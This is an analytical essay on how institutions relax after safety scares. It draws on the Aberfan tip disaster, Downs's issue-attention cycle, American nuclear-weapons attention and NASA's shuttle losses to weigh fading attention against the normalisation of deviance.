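# How institutions move from alarm to routine after a safety scare

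## What happens to institutions after a safety scare

A safety scare is an accident, near miss or public warning that makes institutions treat a hazard as urgent. At first, governments, companies and regulators take exceptional measures, such as stopping work, finding unbudgeted money and listening to engineers they had not listened to before. Later they return to routine management through standing rules, inspections, reports and budgets. Scholars disagree about how to interpret this change. Institutions may have forgotten the danger or learned to control it, or the danger may never have been as large as it looked in the first weeks.

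A safety scare can be an accident, a near miss or a warning. The first two have both happened on the coal tips of South Wales, the heaps of waste that collieries left on the hillsides. On 21 October 1966 a tip above the village of Aberfan slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. That was an accident, and nobody could dispute the harm. In February 2020, after unprecedented rain, about 60,000 tonnes of waste slipped down a hillside at Tylorstown in the Rhondda. The slide blocked a river, buried a water main and broke a sewer, but killed nobody and destroyed no homes, according to *Regulating Coal Tip Safety in Wales* (2022) by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A warning comes before any harm. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists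 publicly asked their colleagues to hold off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had fallen ill from one.

An accident leaves victims and usually leads to an official inquiry. A near miss leaves physical traces, but people can read them as a sign of danger or as proof that the defences worked. A warning leaves only an argument, and if nothing bad follows, it is hard to tell whether the precautions prevented harm or the danger was small.

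A near miss does not always cause a scare. In 1944 a large part of another Aberfan tip slid almost 600 metres down the mountain. Nield (2016) explains in *Tipping point* that the rules required no report because the slide had injured nobody who worked at the mine. News of it never reached the headquarters of the National Coal Board, the state body that later took over the mines.

### From the halt to the ordinary budget

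Institutions tend to respond to a safety scare in the same order. First, somebody halts the activity. An inquiry then gathers evidence and makes recommendations, and a legislature or agency turns some of these into a new rule or office. After that, the safety work competes for staff and money with everything else the institution does.

After Aberfan, Prime Minister Harold Wilson ordered a tribunal of inquiry, which sat for 76 days. Among other things, it recommended a National Tip Safety Committee with qualified experts, according to a blog of the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016). In 1969 Parliament passed the Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act, the first British legislation on the stability of mining waste. Local authorities took on the disused tips, and a land reclamation programme ran for decades.

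Some institutions resist from the start, so not every failure to act after a scare is a case of fading concern. The Coal Board resisted after the Aberfan disaster even with the whole country watching. McLean (2009), in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, recounts that the Board spent many days of the inquiry denying that the same group of tips had also slid in 1963. Afterwards it refused to remove the remaining tips, which violated its own safety criteria, and in 1968 the government took £150,000 from the disaster's charitable fund to help pay for the work.

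### Three changes under one word

"Normalisation" is the usual word for the later part of this sequence, and it covers three changes. Attention to the hazard can fall. Standards can loosen, so that people accept a condition they would once have stopped work to fix. The definition of the hazard can also narrow, until the rules cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

After a safety scare, attention can fall, the standard can loosen, or the definition of the hazard can narrow, and each can happen without the others. Suppose a refrigerated lorry catches fire on a ferry's car deck, and the company orders crews to patrol the deck every thirty minutes and check every vehicle. Five years later, attention may have fallen, so that no newspaper mentions the fire and the directors never ask about it, yet the crews still make every patrol in full. Or the directors may still ask every month, but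 the captains, having found nothing for years, have let the patrols slip to one every two hours. Or the directors may ask and the patrols may run on time, but somebody has rewritten the checklist around the original fire, so crews check refrigerated lorries and walk past electric cars.

The distinction matters because evidence of one change is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A count of newspaper articles measures attention, not how often anyone walks the deck. An audit of the patrol log would reveal the two-hour gaps but miss the electric cars, because the crews did everything on the list.

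### Barry Turner's stages of disaster

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, described disasters as a process that includes the years before and after the event. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied 84 British accident inquiry reports from a ten-year period, according to *The Failure of Foresight* (2022), a review of the book. He had already analysed Aberfan and two other disasters closely in a 1976 article. He divided the process into six stages, each of which has a match in the Aberfan record.

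1. A notionally normal starting point. People share beliefs about what is dangerous, and their rules and habits of precaution fit those beliefs. In the coalfield, a notifiable accident was one that harmed colliery workers.
2. The incubation period. Events that contradict the accepted beliefs pile up, and people either do not notice them or misunderstand them. At Aberfan this went on for at least 22 years, from the slide of 1944.
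3. The precipitating event. An incident links up with the accumulated faults and exposes them. On the morning of the disaster the tip's crew found that the rails of their crane had dropped into a pit three metres deep.
4. The onset. The direct and unanticipated consequences follow. The slide reached the village at about a quarter past nine.
5. Rescue and salvage. People revise their understanding quickly and roughly, enough to deal with the emergency. Rescuers brought out the last living child at eleven o'clock.
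6. Full cultural readjustment. Once the emergency is over, an inquiry reassesses what happened, and institutions change their beliefs, norms and rules to fit.

The incubation period is the best-known part of the model. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* lists four groups of reasons from Turner's book why warnings go unnoticed during this period. The first is rigid belief, which includes dismissing complaints from outsiders and focusing on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one. Merthyr Council had complained in writing about the danger from slurry behind the Pantglas schools. The Coal Board's mechanical engineer claimed to have inspected the tip after that complaint, but McLean reports that he had not.

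Large organisations also have difficulty handling information. The two managers who chose the site for Tip 7, the one that failed, took no map up the mountain, although the Ordnance Survey had marked springs there for decades. An earlier memorandum from a colliery company had warned about sliding tips. The tribunal thought the disaster would probably not have happened if people had heeded the memorandum, but according to the passage that AGU (2016) reprints, the document lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965.

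Turner's other two groups are precautions that are outdated or not followed, and a reluctance to fear the worst. The reporting rule that let the 1944 slide go unrecorded is an example of an outdated precaution. The tribunal's chairman remarked that the same rule did not require the colliery to report the 1966 disaster either. Tip 5 is an example of the reluctance. Aerial photographs from 1951 showed a bulge growing on it, and the colliery kept tipping there until 1956 with no precautions against a failure.

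This is a convincing account of how disasters develop, but a weak basis for predicting them. Macrae (2014) notes that inquiries into health care disasters often find the same litany of early warnings that somebody missed or discounted. But Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Turner's 84 reports therefore cannot show how many organisations filed away a warning memorandum and had no disaster. Turner saw at least part of this problem. He cautioned against judging managers too harshly with hindsight and suggested near misses as a source of comparative data.

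The sixth stage matters most for what happens after a scare, though Turner had less to say about it. His main point is that people face an ill-structured problem before a disaster, because nobody knows which of many oddities matters. The inquiry's recommendations address the problem "as it was later revealed", which is better defined because everybody now knows what mattered.

The 1969 Act dealt mainly with working tips, because a working tip had killed the children of Aberfan. It treated disused tips as a lesser problem. Local authorities could step in only when a tip had already become unstable, and nobody had a general duty to inspect. This was reasonable while the mines were open, but they later closed. The Law Commission counted nearly 2,500 coal tips in Wales, almost all of them disused and about 65 per cent in private hands, mostly with landowners who had no connection to mining. By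 2012 the reclamation work had ended, and most of the specialists had left as the industry shut down.

In Turner's terms, the readjustment of 1969 became the next notionally normal starting point, and a new incubation period began under it. The comparison has limits, since the Law Commission also says that the vast majority of disused tips are no hazard. Still, Parliament wrote the narrower view of the hazard into law within three years of the disaster, without waiting for public interest to fade.

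Readjustment may also not come at all. Nick Pidgeon, who finished the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters* after Turner's death, acknowledged that the original model had assumed it would. Pidgeon and O'Leary later restated the model in the paper *Man-made disasters* (2000), which describes disasters as growing from an incubation of latent errors but does not treat recovery as automatic. In *Cultural Readjustment After Crisis* (2006), Elliott and Smith studied four crises in British football between 1946 and 1989. Each caused heavy casualties, and inquiries and new laws followed, but they found that the industry's beliefs had changed little.

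### Five accounts, and where they part

Turner's model stops roughly where the argument about routine begins. Five accounts take it further.

- Anthony Downs, an American economist, held that public interest in a problem rises and then falls in a regular cycle, and the pressure on officials goes with it.
- Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, held that organisations come to accept as normal what their own standards once treated as a fault.
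- Lee Clarke and Michael Power, who study organisations and auditing, argue that plans and audits can displace the danger itself, so that an institution ends up managing whatever its forms record.
- Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, hold that disciplined routine is how people run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.
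- Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argue that frightened people often overrate a danger at first, so that some of the later relaxation is a fair correction.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Downs writes about publics and Vaughan about engineers, so they could both be right about the same accident. But the accounts disagree on three questions.

A long quiet spell can rule out a high risk of catastrophe, but it can hardly distinguish a low risk from a very low one. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 each year, independently of other years, the chance of fifty years without one would be 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60 per cent. At 1 in 10 a year, it would be about half of one per cent. On the eve of Aberfan's fiftieth anniversary, AGU inferred from the absence of another such disaster in Britain that the tribunal's recommendations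 had been effective. Fifty quiet years give that inference some support, but less than they seem to, and the Tylorstown slide came less than four years later. Wildavsky and Sunstein can fairly use a calm record against the more extreme forecasts, but Vaughan would answer that each uneventful year also makes people readier to accept a fault.

The accounts also differ on whether routine oversight prevents catastrophe. Before 1966 the coalfield had inspectors, but most had risen through the industry, and McLean argues that they shared its culture. As evidence that routine oversight can work, he can point to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which created a standing regime that most observers consider a success. Lord Robens, who led the Coal Board at the time of Aberfan, chaired the committee behind the Act. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in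 AI Development*, take the more pessimistic view that an organisation can complete every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. La Porte and Roberts would reply that the outcome depends on how people carry out the processes, and that people in the organisations they studied did not do so mechanically.

Downs gives reason to doubt that safeguards can last without alarm, at least those that need political support every year. In Wales, the 1969 Act, which cost nothing to keep, was still in force more than fifty years after Aberfan, but the reclamation programme and much of the expertise had gone.

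## The view that public and political attention fades

The public, the press and the legislature can each deal with only a few problems at once. On one view, this is enough to explain why a safety scare ends, even if nobody has decided that the hazard is acceptable or hidden anything. In the month after an accident, a minister can easily get money for inspectors. Two years later, the same request goes to a committee that is busy with a bank failure or a war, and the funding is delayed.

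### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known version of this view comes from Anthony Downs's essay on the American environmental movement, *Up and down with ecology* (1972). Downs observed that American attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even a crucial one, and that an issue usually fades from view with most of the problem unsolved. He divided this process into five stages. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his descriptions of them.

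1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when it does.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Some dramatic series of events alarms the public. Confidence comes with the alarm, partly because Americans press their politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
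3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and large sacrifices. Downs's example is smog, much of which comes from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
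5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Newer issues draw attention away, but the argument depends largely on the third stage, in which people discover the cost and become willing to let the old issue go.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course, generally those with three traits to some degree. Most people hardly suffer from the problem themselves, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. The Welsh coal tips had all three traits once the Aberfan tribunal had reported, because few people lived beneath one, the whole country burned the coal, and stable tips were not newsworthy.

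The fifth stage differs from the first because governments may have set up new agencies and programmes at the height of the alarm. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has lost interest, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the American "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972, with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. It was not the best example, since Congress replaced the office within three years and the successor agency closed in 1981.

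Downs relied on his own impressions rather than counts. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) coded every creation, replacement and abolition of an American federal organisation they could find from March 1933 to July 1982, 2,071 events in all, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. After the peak, activity fell but stayed above its old level. In the five areas they compared, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before.

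That figure supports Downs's point about the fifth stage, but less firmly than it appears to. The number of such events across the whole government also rose, from 293 in the 1950s to 509 in the 1970s (counted here as running to mid-1982), so some of the later activity in areas such as welfare may reflect the general growth of government. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a reorganisation can leave the policy unchanged.

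They also compared the peaks in federal reorganisation with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and reorganisation peaked in the same decade. In four, reorganisation peaked a decade later. These included the environment, Downs's own subject, where 22 of 33 changes came in the 1970s, after public concern had peaked.

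Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government acts. If the public discovers it before, the alarm may have no lasting effect. If the government has already acted, there is an agency with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it, and it will not close just because the public has lost interest.

### Which disasters change policy

Some disasters lead to a law within months, while others lead to very little. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful. Thomas Birkland, the American political scientist who has done the most to work out when they matter, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*.

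In one of Birkland's cases, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over regulating oil spill clean-ups. In another, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. That accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a political arena that was already highly polarised.

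Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, lists the conditions for policy change as media attention, salience for a large part of the public, advocacy groups for the issue and policy ideas already worked out. A disaster can bring media attention and public concern by itself, but the groups and ideas usually have to exist beforehand, because they take years to build and the attention may last only months. Congress had been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years, so it had legislation to pass when the attention came.

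Competing interest groups also influence whether attention fades. *After Disaster* and its sequel deal with groups that want change, but groups that would bear the cost of change are active too. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that interest groups often try either to expand or to contain an issue after a focusing event. A company that expects public interest to pass has a reason to delay action by asking for another round of consultation.

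Acting quickly also carries a risk. A policy brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics, warns that the "lessons" of a disaster may only restate what influential people already wanted. Its example is the use of the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue for invading Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks. If attention is scarce, reformers are right to hurry, but they may adopt whichever measure was ready.

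### American attention to nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1980

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the attention account, because the weapons stayed when the public stopped thinking about them.

The first scare followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In 1946 a group of physicists formed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which aimed to "arouse the American people" to the crisis, according to the Wilson Quarterly. That June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and would not give up its veto over the punishment of violators.

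The two governments had reached deadlock over the plan by the end of the year, too early for fading public attention to have played much part in its failure. But Baruch did warn, in a speech that December, that time "habituates us to existing conditions" and makes them seem less and less threatening.

The historian Paul Boyer took up that remark almost forty years later. His *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) tries to explain why the public seemed to lose interest in nuclear war after 1963, having feared it for more than a decade.

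Several events had raised public fear before that date. In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to appear in wheat and milk, and a full fallout scare took hold. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned against testing with newspaper advertisements and a rally of thousands in Madison Square Garden. A temporary halt to tests was in force by late 1959, and 77 per cent of Americans wanted it to continue.

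Fear of war grew alongside fear of fallout. During the 1961 confrontation over Berlin, the Kennedy administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The following summer, they and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, and the US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963.

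Public interest in nuclear weapons then collapsed, and magazines published far fewer articles about them. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 per cent, and soon the issue disappeared from the list. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war.

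These percentages exaggerate the change, partly because the 1959 answer covered war in general, while the 2 per cent covers only nuclear war. Mueller (1996), a political scientist, also describes the poll question as something of a contest, in which people pick the most notable irritant in the news. Someone who answered "Vietnam" in 1969 may have feared a nuclear war as much as ever. Americans' beliefs about nuclear war, as distinct from how they ranked it, seem to have changed rather little over the four decades after 1945. The empty convention hall is better evidence than the polls, because it shows what people had stopped doing.

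Meanwhile the weapons programmes went ahead. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but the earlier period includes the temporary halt in testing, so the comparison is less striking than Boyer suggests. Engineers learned to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The first strategic arms agreements between the two powers, in 1972, limited missile launchers for five years but did little to restrict the growing power and accuracy of the warheads.

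Boyer thought two popular explanations for the public's loss of interest were partly right but inadequate. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed Hiroshima survivors, argued that people deaden their feelings about nuclear danger, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the military and its contractors for shaping opinion. But numbing and the arms industry were present in both 1959 and 1969, so neither can explain why the public cared in 1959 and not in 1969.

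He offered five reasons that do belong to the period.

- The risk seemed to have fallen. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union improved. Boyer allowed that this part of the relaxation had "a certain rational basis".
- The danger lost its immediacy. Tests went underground, officials said less about civil defence, and memories of Hiroshima dimmed. Television had nothing to film.
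- Civilian nuclear power gave the atom a better reputation. Thirty-seven plants were running by 1973. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and never mentioned weapons.
- Strategy became a subject for specialists, and their main theory was reassuring. Deterrence theory held that each side's ability to destroy the other after an attack would prevent the attack, so a large arsenal could look like a protection.
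- The Vietnam War took over the time and anger of the people who had campaigned against the bomb.

SANE's records show how the Vietnam War drew attention away from nuclear weapons. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on the agenda, and the other items concerned Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that the nuclear issues still needed attention but that Vietnam must come first until the war ended. In 1969 the organisation dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Younger radicals also had other reasons for turning away from the nuclear issue. They disliked SANE's respectable style and assumed that officials in Washington were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. Their organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

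This fits Downs's account in that issues competed for attention and there was no longer anything exciting to watch. The movement's return fits too. Nuclear protest revived in the late 1970s, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives three reasons: the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to work on it, radioactive contamination from power plants had renewed the old fears, and the Cold War had returned.

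But Boyer describes a public that celebrated a treaty and then lost interest. Downs's third stage, in which people realize how much disarmament would require and become discouraged, is almost missing from his account. The treaty addressed fallout, which had contaminated people's milk, but left the arsenals in place. Partial success can therefore end a scare at least as effectively as discouragement, and it may be harder to resist, because people who warn that the work is unfinished have to argue against good news.

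### Fading in behaviour and in accident records

Polls cannot show whether anybody became less careful, so researchers have looked at what companies do in the years after a serious error or disaster, and whether they have another.

The most direct evidence comes from the drug industry. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, based their theory on NASA's two shuttle losses and tested it on firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 firms, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could lead to a drug's withdrawal on safety grounds, a new boxed warning on its label or a regulator's refusal to approve it.

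After such an error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. Firms also tested drugs more and published more scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, which the researchers took as signs of attention to safety. This extra caution declined over time. The researchers argue that safety and innovation compete for the same limited attention, so firms swing between the two. Polidoro reported that no firm in the sample focused sharply on safety and excelled at its other goals at the same time. Staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and a long run without errors can all push a firm back towards innovation.

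This evidence about behaviour supports the view that attention fades inside organisations as well as among the public. The measures are indirect, however. A firm may run fewer trials three years after an error because it has found and fixed the fault. Articles about trials also appear some time after the trials themselves, and patents depend on much besides managers' mood. Haunschild and colleagues argue that the return to other activities leads to further errors, which is the link that matters for safety. But the finding comes from a single industry over eight years, and all the errors came from a third of the firms.

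Other researchers have used accidents themselves as the outcome. In a 2009 study of coal mining, Peter Madsen examined how an organisation's past disasters affect its chance of another, and in 2010 he and Vinit Desai studied success and failure in orbital rocket launches. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis read these and similar studies as showing that more severe failures produce more learning and that recent experience is more valuable than old experience.

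In the launch study, knowledge gained from failures did decay, but more slowly than knowledge gained from successes, which goes partly against the attention account. Such studies provide more information about accidents than polls can, but they only infer knowledge from an organisation's later record. They therefore cannot show whether a launch company improved because its engineers remembered, a regulator changed a rule or the company bought a better engine.

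If managers count a near miss as a success because nobody was hurt, its lesson should fade as quickly as the lessons of other successes. This is an inference from the launch study, not one of its findings, but it would help explain why the Aberfan slide of 1944 left so little trace in the organisation that later ran the tips.

Liu and Triantis put these ideas into a simulation of a single firm. A serious error raises the firm's attention, which then erodes by a constant fraction of whatever is left. If the time constant of that erosion were 24 months, about 37 per cent of the extra attention would remain after two years and 14 per cent after four. Knowledge, K, follows the firm's attention to safety, S, with a delay:

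- when S is above K, knowledge grows at the rate (S − K) / Te, where Te is the time it takes to absorb experience;
- when S is below K, knowledge decays at the rate (K − S) / Td, where Td is the time it takes to lose it.

Knowledge therefore keeps growing after attention has begun to fall, and peaks only when attention has dropped to the same level as knowledge. A firm with a long Td can stay careful for years after its directors have stopped asking about the accident. In the simulations, firms that stressed safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The model uses no new data, so it is not a test of these claims, but it does show that a single process can cause attention to fade years before caution does.

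### Whether less attention means less safety

That delay leads to the main objection, which is that the attention account may describe newspapers and legislatures correctly but explain little about safety, because a rule can work without public attention. Downs's own subject, the environment, is an example. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of ten years of opinion polls, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted.

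The test ban supports the objection too. For most parents, its purpose was to get strontium out of the milk. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the open air, and neither resumed after the protests ended. The fall in concern about that hazard was therefore a sensible response to a solution that worked.

Public attention does matter for problems that the first rule doesn't cover. After 1963, a campaign to limit nuclear arsenals would have needed support from the same public that had won the test ban, but that public was preoccupied with Vietnam. The Office of Economic Opportunity needed enough money every year but did not get it.

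The view is therefore most convincing about the reforms still unfinished when attention fades after a scare. It explains why a second law is much harder to pass than the first, and why reformers who wait for better evidence may find that no one is still paying attention. It is weaker on what happens inside an organisation whose staff keep watching the hazard. NASA's engineers examined the damage to their shuttles after repeated flights, discussed it in formal reviews and recorded it, but the agency still lost two crews.

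## The view that organisations learn to accept the danger

NASA lost the space shuttles *Challenger*, during launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia*, on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. A fault with a long history caused each loss, and the engineers responsible for the part knew about it. Diane Vaughan traces NASA's acceptance of both faults to a series of decisions that each made sense at the time, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

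"Deviance" here means a departure from the organisation's own standards. Scorching, for example, is deviant only if the part's specification rules it out. When such a part scorches, engineers can stop and fix it, or they can examine the damage, judge it tolerable and fly again. Once they have accepted the damage often enough, it becomes the working standard. This can happen even while people are paying close attention. NASA's engineers accepted the damage partly because they had inspected it so many times.

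### Erosion in the booster joints

The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The design did not allow for gas to erode the rings, but engineers found that it had done so on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how the evidence looked to the engineers as it arrived. Some signals were mixed. A ring would come back eroded from one flight, but the next flight would show less damage or none, so the engineers believed they had understood the problem and fixed it. Other signals were weak because the damage, though worse than the engineers had accepted before, occurred in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect a repeat. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle launched after several exceptionally cold nights and came back with the worst leakage of hot gas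 past the seals yet seen, but another cold spell like that seemed unlikely. Eventually erosion became so common that the signal was routine, and the engineers took the pattern as a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

*Challenger*'s last launch came a year after that cold one. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006), in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, list the delays that preceded it. NASA had first planned the mission for July 1985. It postponed the launch three times in the last five weeks, and on 27 January a problem with a hatch handle stopped another attempt. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall into the twenties Fahrenheit that night, several degrees below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold. The next morning the O-rings in one joint failed to seal,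 flame escaped and burned through to the fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, which found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had tested the joint well enough to learn why it kept departing from its specification. It also found that on the eve of the launch NASA had asked Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. The engineers could not prove that it was unsafe, partly because nobody had analysed the flight history carefully enough. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to treating earlier flights with damaged rings as evidence of safety. He called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong", because the designers had not expected any.

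### Why nobody stepped in

Engineers make mistakes in every large project, and NASA had several levels of review to catch them. Vaughan therefore needs to explain why this mistake went uncorrected for years. Her account has three layers, and the engineers' decisions are only the innermost.

NASA was under pressure to fly. It depended on Congress for its money every year, and it had won approval for the shuttle by promising frequent, economical flights. Vaughan argues that this pressure turned a purely technical culture into a "culture of production", in which cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. Managers still always stopped flights for a fault that could clearly destroy the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. But they did not delay flights for a thorough study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed able to withstand.

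The outermost layer is structural secrecy, the way an organisation's divisions and reporting lines hide how serious a problem is even though nobody is concealing it. Before each launch NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, which was formal, adversarial and open to anyone. But each tier relied on the analysis of the project group that knew the part best. If that group called the erosion acceptable, its judgement passed up the hierarchy as the next tier's starting point. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at intervals.

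Everyone at NASA who needed to know about the O-rings knew about them, so better disclosure alone would not have helped. Most people also followed the rules, and Vaughan reports that staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed every procedure.

Her view conflicts with that of the Rogers Commission, which mostly blamed individual managers for failing to pass information upwards. The commission also examined schedule pressure, but it blamed NASA's leaders for creating that pressure and said little about the White House and Congress.

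### What the reforms after *Challenger* changed

NASA took the Commission's report seriously. It spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters before it flew again, and it transferred the managers responsible for the decision or let them retire early. It also reviewed every item on its list of critical parts. The table lists some of the Commission's main recommendations and what had become of them by the second accident.

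| Recommendation in 1986 | What NASA did | Position by early 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the booster joint, whatever the cost or delay | Redesigned and requalified it | The new joint had flown 87 missions before *Columbia*'s last without destroying a shuttle |
| Create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency | Created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation | Centre safety staff still drew their money from the programmes they checked |
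| Review the management structure, because project managers answered mainly to their own centres | Moved control of the shuttle from Johnson Space Center to headquarters | Control had gone back to Johnson in 1996 and returned to headquarters in 2002 |
| Set a flight rate that matches the resources | Promised to put safety before schedule | NASA was working to a fixed date for a space station launch |
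| Treat the shuttle as experimental | Stopped describing it as "operational" | NASA still planned as if it could launch on or near any set date |

NASA never gave the safety office the authority that the Commission had asked for, so that failure had nothing to do with fading memories. Other reforms worked for a time, until budget cuts weakened them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the shuttle budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. The workforce, including contractors, shrank from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. At headquarters, the number of civil servants assigned to the shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

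In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by three to five per cent a year. One reason was a belief that it had overreacted to the Commission and built up a bloated, costly system of inspections. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less NASA oversight. NASA's outside safety panel replied that the word "mature" smacked of complacency.

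When NASA decided to return control of the programme to Johnson, the head of the shuttle programme, Bryan O'Connor, argued against it and then resigned. He pointed out that the headquarters arrangement had run for ten years without a mishap. But Kraft's committee concluded from the same safe flights that the vehicle no longer needed so much supervision.

It is uncertain how much the cuts contributed to the accident. A 1994 review found that the early savings came mainly from efficiencies that did not significantly affect the programme's basic capabilities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had threatened safety, but it judged that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

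Vaughan uses this history to challenge the explanation that organisations simply forget. She accepts that nobody can tell how much laxity and forgetting affected NASA, but argues that the outside forces behind the first accident were still there in the 1990s, so even an agency that forgot nothing would have faced the same pressure. This is a fair correction to the attention account, but the two explanations overlap. NASA could not get more money partly because Congress and the White House had stopped treating space flight as urgent, which is close to what Downs would predict.

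### Foam on the fuel tank

The fault that destroyed *Columbia* predated the reforms. The external tank held liquid hydrogen at −253 °C and liquid oxygen at −183 °C, and insulating foam stopped ice from forming on it. Ice or foam that broke loose could hit the orbiter's heat shield, parts of which were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. The original specification therefore allowed no debris from the critical area of the tank, apart from material lost to normal heating, and required the shield to withstand only a trivial impact.

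On the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that if they had known about the debris in advance, they would have struggled to clear the shuttle to fly. But Vaughan points out that normalisation had begun before that launch. The designers had always expected to replace some damaged tiles between flights and had budgeted for it, so the damage looked like a maintenance task.

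The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. In June 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away. Project managers reported that the tiles were repaired, and NASA closed the case without fixing what had made the foam break off.

In December 1988, on the second flight after the *Challenger* accident, debris from a booster's nose cap struck the orbiter *Atlantis* 707 times and knocked off a tile. By luck, a thick aluminium plate lay behind that tile. The commander later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA changed the nose-cap material and treated the issue as closed at the next readiness review, although the flight's investigators had recommended that the programme seek ways to eliminate debris in general.

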